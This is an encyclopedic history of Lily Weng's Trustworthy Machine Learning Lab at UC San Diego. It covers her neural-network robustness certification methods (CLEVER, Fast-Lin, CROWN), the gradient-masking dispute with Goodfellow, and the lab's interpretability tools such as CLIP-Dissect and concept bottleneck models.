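# Lily Weng's Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab at UC San Diego: founding and history

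## Weng's path from MIT to San Diego and the start of the lab

The Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab at the University of California San Diego works on making neural networks more reliable and easier to understand. Most of its research is on robustness or interpretability. Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, an assistant professor at the university's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute (HDSI), runs the lab with a team of graduate students.

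A neural network is a model that uses layers of simple units to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog". Each unit, or neuron, combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a single number, its activation. The weights that determine how a neuron combines these numbers are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, and a large network has millions or billions of them. This is why a network can work well even when its makers can't explain how it reached a particular answer.

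An adversarial example is an input with a slight change, often invisible to people, that makes a model get it wrong. Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct when its input changes slightly, whether an attacker or mere chance caused the change. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes inside, in terms that people can understand. A network can have one of these qualities without the other: it may hold steady under every small change and still base its decisions on something nobody has identified. UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, a news story about Weng's research, gives the example of a self-driving car that stops abruptly and offers no explanation. Weng (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning*, treated robustness and interpretability as two vital parts of the same goal. (Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered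 neural networks.)

### From circuits to neural networks

According to her staff profile at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, Weng earned a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2013, both in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University, and then a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 2020.

Weng's early research had little to do with AI. Her homepage from shortly before she moved to San Diego, *Welcome to Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng’s Homepage!*, lists work on combinatorics, microwave circuits and signal integrity (whether an electrical signal keeps its shape as it crosses a circuit), and uncertainty quantification in silicon photonics, the technology of chips that carry light. It also includes robust regression and robust PCA, statistical methods that tolerate some corrupted data, and three entries on the robustness of neural networks.

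Uncertainty quantification in photonics studies how much small manufacturing variations change a device's behaviour. That is close to the question Weng took up at MIT, which was how much small changes to an input change a neural network's behaviour. The photonics work could plausibly have led her to the subject, but she did not draw that connection on the homepage, so it is an inference from the list.

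Weng dates her robustness research to 2017. Her adviser at MIT was Luca Daniel, of the electrical engineering and computer science department. Her thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks*, collected several methods for measuring and proving a network's robustness. Weng gives August 2020 as the date of her PhD; MIT's library catalogued the thesis under September.

The biography for Weng's Stanford talk *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of her career before San Diego. It lists undated research internships at Google DeepMind, IBM Research and Mitsubishi Electric Research Lab, and one year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. That lab, a joint venture between MIT and IBM, began with a ten-year investment of $240 million, according to its *2023 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

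Weng's position during that year is unclear. Neither the Stanford biography nor the one for a later talk in Illinois Tech's *ECE Seminar Series* gives a job title for it. She could have been a postdoc or a staff researcher. The first entry in the homepage's work history is research on "enhancing robustness of deep neural networks & AI safety", and the list appears to run from newest to oldest. If so, she spent the year working on making networks more robust, after a thesis mostly about measuring their robustness.

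### When the lab began

The lab's usual start date, about 2021, is inferred from several records that agree with one another, though some are much stronger evidence than others.

The best evidence for when the lab started is Tuomas Oikarinen's *CV*, which lists a PhD at UC San Diego with Weng as adviser and a research assistant job there, both beginning in September 2021. A professor with a PhD student and a research programme has a lab in the ordinary sense of the word, so the lab had started by then.

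Weng's own dates also place her arrival in the second half of 2021, since she received her PhD in August 2020 and then spent one year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. In November of that year, *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) listed her as a member of HDSI. This evidence does not establish the month in which her appointment took effect; July and September would both fit.

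UC San Diego's notice *Five New Faculty Members Join the Ranks*, which the university's *News Archive* dates to December 30, 2022, introduced HDSI's new professors for the academic year 2022–23, and Weng was not among them. Her absence fits an arrival a year earlier, but it is weaker evidence and would prove very little on its own.

The group may have existed before it took its current name. Its account on the code-hosting site GitHub is called Trustworthy-ML-Lab and includes a repository named DSC-210-NLA-FA22, apparently for a fall 2022 course. This suggests that the name was in use around that time, but it doesn't show when Weng chose it.

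Weng also uses the phrase "my lab" to include work that predates it. In her 2024 summary, she credited her lab with robustness research going back to 2017, when she was still a graduate student. The robustness methods of 2018 and 2019 came from MIT, and Weng brought them with her to San Diego.

### The institute around it

HDSI was new when Weng joined. Taner Halıcıoğlu, who graduated from UC San Diego in computer science in 1996 and later became Facebook's first full-time hire, gave $75 million in 2017 to create it. The institute began work in 2018 as an independent academic unit, which means it hires its own professors and teaches its own students. It offers the university's undergraduate major and minor in data science and three graduate programmes. By the end of 2022, about 50 professors had full or partial appointments there.

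In July 2024 the Regents, the University of California's governing board, approved a new School of Computing, Information and Data Sciences, which brought together HDSI and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. In 2026, after a further pledge of $50 million, the university named it the Halıcıoğlu School of Data Science and Computing. According to UC San Diego's *$125 Million in Combined Giving Establishes the Halıcıoğlu School*, the donor's total was $125 million and the university system's academic senate still had to approve the name. Weng's post stayed in HDSI throughout these changes.

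Her second affiliation, with the Department of Computer Science and Engineering, was useful from the beginning. Oikarinen enrolled for a PhD in computer science and engineering, not in data science, and Yilan Chen, who was first author on the November 2021 paper, belonged to the same department.

### One professor, a few students

A lab like Weng's is a single professor's group. The professor is the principal investigator, who applies for grants and is responsible for the research, and most of the members are students the professor advises. A research center normally brings several professors together under a director, and its budget and name can continue after any of them leaves. A lab doesn't need that structure, so it can start when a new professor takes on a student, and it usually closes or moves when the professor leaves.

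When the US National Science Foundation funded her project "Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning", Weng called the award meaningful for someone who was junior faculty and a "single principal investigator". In a story about the Intel Rising Star Faculty Award, UC San Diego credited the work to Weng and her students.

Oikarinen is the only early member who can be shown to have come from MIT. As an undergraduate there, he studied computer science and philosophy, and from September 2019 to May 2021 he worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. This work led to a paper with Weng, Daniel and two other MIT researchers, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They first posted it in August 2020, the month Weng received her PhD. A later version lists Oikarinen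 and Weng at UC San Diego and their three co-authors still at MIT.

The paper studies agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots while attackers slightly alter what the agents observe. The Atari agent scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues computes lower and upper limits on each score that hold for any change to the observation up to a chosen size. If the best action's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others, no change within that size can make the agent switch. Training therefore penalises overlap between the ranges, and does so more heavily where the alternative action is much worse, since switching between two equally good moves does no harm. The full training loss is κ·L(nominal) + (1 − κ)·L(adversarial), where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary performance counts against resistance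 to attack. The agents withstood attacks up to five times stronger than agents from earlier work could, and needed between a tenth and a half of the computation of a leading earlier method.

Chen was probably the other early member, though the evidence is thinner than for Oikarinen. Chen is first author on a paper with a San Diego address and with Weng listed last, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher. The paper is also a different sort of work, pure theory with a robustness result.

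Chen and colleagues connected neural networks to the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes of data with the widest margin it can find. A support vector machine relies on a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. For a neural network there is a natural choice of kernel, which compares how the output for each input would respond to small changes in the weights. In ordinary networks this kernel shifts as training goes on. In the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer it stays fixed, and the authors showed that a network trained with the support vector machine's loss then follows exactly the same equation as the machine itself:

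df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C · Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

f(x) is the output for input x, t is training time, C is a constant, and yᵢ is the correct label, +1 or −1, of training example xᵢ. The sum includes only the examples that the model still gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. Each of these examples pulls the output towards its own label, and the pull is stronger the more the example resembles x. The term −f(x) pulls the output back towards zero, which keeps the model simple. For networks of finite width m, the match is approximate, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(m)/√m.

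Chen and colleagues used the result to produce robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change below a stated size can alter the model's decision on a given input. The standard method carries bounds forward layer by layer, but for infinitely wide networks those bounds become too loose to be useful. The equivalence gave them another method. The new group's first theoretical paper therefore continued the earlier work on robustness, though Chen and colleagues also hoped that the simpler model would help people understand how networks train and generalise.

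The lab kept ties to Weng's earlier employers. Lam Nguyen, the second author of that paper, worked at IBM Research, and Oikarinen spent the summer of 2022 as an intern at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. There he developed a method for converting an existing network into one that makes decisions using concepts people can understand. This was one of the first substantial interpretability projects from Weng's lab.

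### The added word in the mission statement

On the homepage that announced her move, Weng wrote that her vision was to make the next generation of AI systems "more robust, reliable, trustworthy and safer". The list in her current HDSI profile also includes "explainable".

The fifth adjective appeared after Weng reached San Diego. She was already an assistant professor when she gave *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks*, an undated talk to a local machine-learning group, and her biography for that talk still has only the four adjectives. The earliest dated text with all five is the biography for the Stanford talk of July 31, 2025. The word was therefore added at some point in a period of nearly four years, probably well before the end.

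This doesn't reliably date the lab's change of direction, because academics reuse their biographies for years. The abstract of the San Diego talk is almost word for word the abstract of the thesis, so Weng may have sent the organisers an old text. In any case, the work came too early for the wording to matter much. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect, a tool that describes in words what individual neurons respond to, appeared at a major conference in 2023.

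Apart from the new adjective, the profile closely follows the older biography. It keeps all four of the original aims and adds a final sentence about the "automated interpretability tools" Weng's group had already built. Her 2024 summary is firmer evidence than either version because it is dated and detailed. It devotes one part to robust machine learning and another to interpretable machine learning, and nearly all the work listed in the second part came from San Diego.

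## Measuring and proving robustness: the work Weng brought with her

Researchers usually test a network's robustness by attacking it. An attack program starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and searches for an adversarial example. If the program succeeds with a change of size 0.8, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.8. If it fails, the network may be safe, or the program may have missed an adversarial example. Defences that withstood the attacks available at the time often failed against stronger ones. In her 2020 thesis, Weng tried to measure robustness to both deliberate changes and ordinary noise.

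The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters a network's decision. A successful attack gives an upper limit on it. A safety claim needs a lower limit, meaning a radius within which no change alters the decision, and a robustness certificate proves such a limit. If the true minimum is 0.4, a certificate may give 0.1, which is overcautious, but it can never give 0.5. An estimate could give 0.5, and the error would not be detectable from the number alone. Weng's thesis contains methods for both certifying and estimating the minimum, and the difference between them led to a public dispute.

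### CLEVER, an estimate

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Weng and Huan Zhang, then at UC Davis, contributed equally. Their co-authors included Luca Daniel, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UC Davis. Weng, Zhang and these three also wrote the CROWN paper later that year.

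A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. CLEVER starts from the margin g(x), which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. It also needs L, the steepest slope of that margin anywhere in a region around the original input x₀. The safe radius is then

r = g(x₀) / L

Suppose the margin is 2 and the slope is never steeper than L = 4. Any change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 lowers the margin by less than 2, so the predicted class still scores higher than its rival. The safe radius is therefore 0.5. Repeating the calculation for every rival and keeping the smallest radius covers all possible mistakes. The result can't exceed the size of the region in which L holds.

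This much is proven, but L is hard to find, because an image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can check the slope at every nearby point. For each image and rival class, Weng and her co-authors instead drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, calculated the slope at each point and kept the steepest slope from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the distribution of such maxima can converge only to one of three families. The slopes here have an upper limit, so the researchers fitted the reverse Weibull family, which also has one, and used the fitted limit as their estimate of L.

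The fitted value can still be too low. If the true steepest slope in the example were 8, the formula would guarantee a radius of only 0.25, half the score of 0.5.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, most CLEVER scores were smaller than the changes the attacks needed, as a lower limit should be. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the average score for randomly chosen rival classes was 0.299, measured as straight-line distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest of the time, needed an average change of 0.647. But some scores were clearly wrong as lower limits, because an attack succeeded with a smaller change. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, this happened on at most 4% of images for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but on 15% to 25% for a third network, Inception-v3, depending on the rival class. In most of these cases, the score was only slightly larger than the attack's change.

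### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Three months later, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, described a simple way to produce a falsely high score, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). He imagined putting a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network to round each pixel to one of about 255 levels. The network works as before. But a staircase is flat except at the edges of its steps, so the slope at randomly sampled points will almost surely be zero. CLEVER then rates the network as extremely robust, although small changes to the input can still fool it.

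The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also considered a version with a very narrow ramp in place of each jump. This function meets the theory's conditions, but the narrower its extremely steep ramps are, the less likely a sample is to land on one. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's slopes no longer help an attacker, whether by design or by accident. Rounding inside a computer can have the same effect without warning. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

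Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They had designed CLEVER for people who can see inside their own network and would therefore know about the staircase. Their remedy came from earlier work on attacking masked networks. Since rounding barely changes an image, one can pass the image through the staircase as usual but ignore the staircase when calculating slopes.

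They tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of masking, cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and compressing the image as a JPEG. If the masking had still worked on CLEVER, the scores should have risen sharply. For random rival classes, the average score instead fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with the reduced colour depth and 0.278 with the JPEG compression.

Goodfellow was right that CLEVER can't guarantee anything, and Weng and her coauthors themselves called it an estimated lower bound. Their reply shows only that a user who knows about a masking layer can correct for it, at least for rounding and compression, a possibility Goodfellow had already allowed for. The correction doesn't help a user who is unaware of the masking, so Weng and her coauthors went too far in writing that the concerns could be "safely eliminated".

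The reply also introduced a second version of the score, which accounts for curvature as well as slope but was not clearly an improvement. On a small network for colour photographs, it gave a higher score than the original for 82% of images when the rival was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the rival was chosen at random.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN, certificates

Weng and Zhang were already working on proofs of robustness by the time of the reply. In the same month as Goodfellow's critique, they and their colleagues released *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which described CLEVER as an estimate without certificates and offered two algorithms that do provide them.

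Calculating the exact minimum was practical only for tiny networks. Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons. The team also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of neurons. (P = NP would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.) The proof covers changes measured by their total over all pixels. For 10,000 neurons the factor is about nine, so a fast certificate has to be very cautious on at least some networks.

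One of the two algorithms, Fast-Lip, keeps CLEVER's formula but replaces the sampled slope with a proven upper bound on the slope. The other, Fast-Lin, gave larger certified radii in most of the tests. Fast-Lin works on ReLU networks, in which a neuron takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that, for all allowed changes to the image, z stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If the whole range is positive, the neuron simply passes z on. If the whole range is negative, its output is zero. The difficult case is a range that crosses zero, because the function has a bend there. Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

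u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

If a neuron's input z can range from −1 to 3, the slope is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). This line matches the neuron's output at both ends, giving 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3. The lower line, 0.75z, gives only 2.25 at z = 3, where the neuron outputs 3.

A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs. Fast-Lin finds an upper bound on that sum by using the upper line wherever the weight is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative, and it does the reverse to find a lower bound. Adding and scaling straight lines gives more straight lines, so the algorithm can repeat the substitution back through every layer until two linear functions of the image enclose the network's output. It finds the ranges l and u in the same way, starting with the first layer.

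If no pixel may change by more than ε, the lowest value that the margin's lower linear function can take is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. If this minimum is above zero, the decision can't change. The algorithm tries different values of ε to find the largest one that passes this test. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure using a different mathematical approach.

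Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, dropped the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU function. Their method, CROWN, sets a to 1 when u is at least |l|, and to 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the lower line and the function.

For the range from −1 to 3, CROWN's lower line is z itself, which matches the neuron exactly for all positive inputs. The area between the line and the function is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for Fast-Lin. CROWN's line is slightly worse for negative inputs, giving −1 instead of −0.75 at the end of the range. CROWN can also handle smoothly curved functions such as tanh and sigmoid, which Fast-Lin can't.

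The two certification papers used the same networks and test images for several experiments, so their results are comparable. The table gives the average for 100 images with random rival classes, measured by the largest change to any one pixel. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Fast-Lin certificate | CROWN certificate | CLEVER estimate | Exact minimum | Carlini–Wagner attack |
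|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | – | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.0793 | infeasible | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.0112 | infeasible | 0.0218 |

CROWN's certificates were 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on the MNIST network and 26% larger on the CIFAR-10 network. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, CROWN took 16.7 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network and Fast-Lin took 9.0, both using one processor core. These times were fast for 2018. Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip were 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods that solve linear programs (a standard type of optimisation problem), with certificates usually only about 10% smaller.

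But on the larger networks, even CROWN's certificates were about thirteen times smaller than the changes the attack needed. The true minimum lies somewhere between the two. If pixel values span a range of 1, as in the CLEVER experiments, then 0.0017 is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, so the certificate, though valid, ruled out very little.

Certificates were more informative for networks built to resist attack. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. On a three-layer MNIST network, it raised the average Fast-Lin certificate from 0.022 to 0.173. The certificate proved a larger safe radius for the tested images, whereas an attack could only have suggested that the defence worked.

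The thesis includes two further methods. CNN-Cert extends certification to convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. PROVEN gives probabilistic guarantees, which limit the chance that random noise will change a decision but do not rule it out.

### What became of CROWN

Zhang, now at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, leads the team behind α,β-CROWN, a verifier that grew out of CROWN. It adjusts the enclosing lines to each problem instead of setting them by a fixed rule. It can also split an uncertain neuron into two cases. For the neuron with inputs from −1 to 3, one case covers −1 to 0, where the output is exactly 0, and the other covers 0 to 3, where the output is exactly z, so neither case leaves a gap between the lines. The number of cases can double with each split, so the verifier runs on graphics processors for speed.

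VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests how well such tools work. A verifier has to prove a stated property of a network or find a counterexample before time runs out. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and the organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, was second with 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties, found counterexamples to 1,082 others, and gave no wrong answers.

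One set of problems used image classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and removed every case that plain CROWN could verify, because those were too easy. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on the same combination of linear bounds and case splitting.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues report in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN won every round from 2021 to 2025. For the next round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists it with the full score of 100 on at least eight sets of problems, including one where it tied with five other tools. Engineers can now also use it through commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for networks that advise aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions.

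Weng was not on the winning teams of 2021 or 2025. The VNN-COMP (2021) award went to nine people, including Zhang, Hsieh and Kolter. The later wins are good evidence that CROWN's basic approach was sound, but Zhang and other researchers deserve most of the credit for developing it into a leading verifier.

### From certifying networks to training agents

Weng meanwhile extended her work on robustness to reinforcement learning. She and Oikarinen began developing RADIAL-RL, a method for training agents, at MIT and continued in San Diego. Like Fast-Lin and CROWN, it uses guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, but it applies them during training.

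RADIAL-RL uses the calculation to help produce a more robust network, whereas Fast-Lin and CROWN use it to measure how robust a finished network is.

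## The turn to interpretability, 2022 to 2024

The lab turned to interpretability in 2022. That April, Oikarinen and Weng released CLIP-Dissect, their tool for describing neurons in words. Their next interpretability project, the label-free concept bottleneck model, came out of Oikarinen's internship that summer. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

Weng had already touched on interpretability in a 2020 workshop paper, *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, which applied robustness certification to maps that show which parts of an image mattered to a model's decision.

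Weng and Oikarinen have given general reasons for studying interpretability, but neither appears to have said publicly why they began to focus on it. The CLIP-Dissect paper argues that people need to understand networks before trusting them in safety-critical tasks, and that this understanding can expose failures and biases. Weng gave Bruch a similar argument in *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand*, citing healthcare and autonomous vehicles.

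### CLIP-Dissect: describing neurons in words

A neuron explanation is a short text description of what activates a neuron. Researchers first wrote these by hand, after looking at the images that activated a neuron most. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, automated the work with Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled individual pixels with concepts. The method finds the image regions where a neuron is most active and checks how much they overlap with the pixels labelled with each concept, such as "car" or "dog". It can't find a concept that is missing from Broden, and adding one means labelling more pixels.

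*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the pixel labels with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one space, where their similarity is easy to calculate. The user supplies a network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of concepts. Most of the experiments used the 20,000 most common English words as the list.

CLIP first scores every image against every concept, which gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept. The network then processes the same images, and the program records how strongly the neuron activates on each. Finally, the program compares these activations with every column of the matrix and labels the neuron with the concept whose column matches best.

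Here is an invented case with four images and two concepts:

| Image | Score for "dog" | Score for "beach" | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Empty beach | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| City street | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The neuron activates most on the dog on the beach, which fits both concepts, so its responses to the sofa and the empty beach are needed to tell the two apart. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of positive numbers are exactly proportional. It is 0.99 between the activations and the "dog" column and 0.69 for "beach", so the neuron gets the label "dog".

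With real networks cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got their best results from a measure they called SoftWPMI, which uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. In simplified form, the score of a concept t for a neuron with top images B is

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

The first term is high if CLIP detects the concept in all the top images. The second lowers the score of concepts that also match the top images of many other neurons, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

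The choice of similarity function greatly affects accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng compared functions on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the correct names are known because each neuron stands for one ImageNet class. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, the program named 95.0% of the neurons correctly with SoftWPMI but only 15.9% with cosine similarity.

They compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on 267 final-layer neurons of a scene-recognition network, all with class names that appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% correctly and Network Dissection 43.82%, even though Network Dissection had access to the human labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds. On the same graphics processor, MILAN, which learns to write descriptions from human examples, took 55 minutes, and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

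Final-layer neurons are an easy test, though, because each is trained to track a named class. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 of them at random and judged the description a good match for 65.5% on average. That figure is less reliable than the others because they were evaluating their own method. Other researchers have since run independent tests.

CLIP-Dissect could sometimes name a concept that was absent from the images. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. But it averages a neuron's activation over the whole image, which loses information about position and makes simple local patterns harder to identify. It also works only where CLIP does, which may rule out specialised subjects such as astronomical images. And a single word can't describe a neuron that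 responds to different things at different levels of activation.

### Label-free concept bottleneck models

CLIP-Dissect explains an existing network, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a network designed to be explainable. A CBM first scores human-readable concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. A CBM for birds might score "red crest" and "short beak", multiply each score by a weight for each species, and pick the species with the highest total. A person can see which concepts determined the prediction, or correct a wrong score and see whether the prediction changes.

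Early CBMs needed training images labeled for every concept. CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, has labels for 312 attributes, but few other datasets have similar labels. CBMs also tended to be less accurate than ordinary networks, because their final decision can't use anything missing from the concept list. On CUB, one earlier type of CBM, using concepts from experts, was 59.6% accurate, compared with 76.7% for a standard network.

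In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues aimed to remove the need for concept labels while keeping most of the accuracy. Their method converts an existing network into a concept bottleneck model in four steps.

It first uses the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Several filters then remove concepts longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a class name (recognising a lemon by the concept "lemon" explains nothing), near-duplicates of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images.

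The next two steps create the concept layer. The program records CLIP's score for each pair of training image and concept, along with the original network's internal features for each image. It then trains one new neuron per concept to combine those features so that its activations follow CLIP's scores. CLIP-Dissect does the reverse, looking for the concept that fits an existing neuron. The program then drops the concepts that the new neurons can't match well enough.

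The last step is to train a final layer that turns concept scores into a decision. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, which leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class. The original network stays unchanged throughout.

The ImageNet version used 4,505 concepts and was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the original ResNet-50. Oikarinen and colleagues believed it was the first CBM to work at that scale. They also tested an ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer but no concepts, which reached 74.35%. Sparsity therefore accounted for about 1.8 of the 4.2 percentage points lost, and the concepts for the rest. On CUB, the label-free model scored 74.31%, well above the earlier CBM, without using the human concept labels.

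### Inaccurate and leaking concepts

These accuracy figures don't show whether the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. A score can be wrong, as when a model gives a bird a high score for a feature that isn't in the picture. Some of GPT-3's concepts, such as "loud music", can't be seen in an image.

Concept leakage is harder to notice. It occurs when the final layer uses information in the scores that the concept names don't describe. Suppose a network's features are two numbers, a and b, and a CBM has two "concepts" that are really a + b and a − b. Half their sum is a and half their difference is b, so the final layer can recover both features. It can then make exactly the same decisions as the original network, even if the concepts are labeled with two random words instead of "wings" and "beak".

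Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. They considered a concept layer with random weights and no training at all, and asked how closely a final layer on top of it could copy a classifier that uses the original features directly. The average squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where d is the number of features, k is the number of concepts (up to d), w is the original classifier's list of weights, and λ_max measures how much the features vary. The limit shrinks as concepts are added and reaches zero when k equals d. The label-free ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a final layer free to use every concept could have copied the original classifier even if the concepts were meaningless.

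The label-free model's sparse final layer restricts such copying, but Srivastava and colleagues found that 25 to 35 concepts per class were still too many. They proposed measuring the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer, and recommended comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to check. In the label-free bird model, keeping only the five largest weights per class changed 49% of the decisions, so a list of its top five concepts would often have been a misleading explanation.

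Their own model, VLG-CBM, also starts with a language model's list of concepts for each class, but it replaces CLIP's scores with Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in images from a text description. For each training image, Grounding DINO looks for the concepts listed for that image's class and draws a box around each one it finds. Concepts that never get a confident box, such as "loud music", are dropped. The concept layer learns from the resulting yes-or-no labels, with extra training on image crops that show a single concept.

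The table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, with the original network's unrestricted accuracy for comparison.

| Dataset | Random concept layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% | 88.80% |
| CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% | 76.70% |
| ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% | 76.13% |

The label-free CBM lost nearly 12 points on ImageNet under the stricter limit, and on CUB it did worse than a random layer. VLG-CBM came close to the original networks on all three datasets. Bruch reported that VLG-CBM beat existing models by up to 51 percent. That figure matches its 51-point lead on CIFAR-100 over LM4CV, which scored below the random layer there. Its lead over the label-free CBM was about 9 points.

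### Independent criticism and newer methods

The most serious criticism of VLG-CBM concerns how it labels its training images. It uses Grounding DINO to detect only the concepts listed for each image's class, so a concept listed for only one bird species can be labeled positive only in pictures of that species. Learning the concept is then almost the same as learning the species. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this on CUB in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* by replacing the concepts with random words. VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy, with only one or two concepts contributing to each prediction.

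This is strong evidence that VLG-CBM leaks in a way that NEC can't detect. Limiting a model to five concepts does little good if one of them effectively encodes the answer. Weng had told Bruch that a low NEC could make a model use "only relevant, understandable information", which now looks too optimistic. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially.

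*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) directly tested whether the concept scores are correct by comparing several methods' scores with known concept labels. VLG-CBM came just behind the paper's own method on CUB, but trailed it by up to about 37 percentage points on other datasets. The paper's method had the advantage of learning from a small number of human labels. On CUB, labels for less than 1% of the training concepts improved on raw CLIP scores by about 32%.

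In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) argued that when a network's concept scores come from CLIP, they reflect CLIP's measure of similarity rather than the network's own, and the network may pick up CLIP's biases. They instead used the class names and the network's own predictions to train a small add-on that translates the network's features into the space of a text-only language model. The add-on can then score an image against any word, and the final weights come from the similarity between words and class names.

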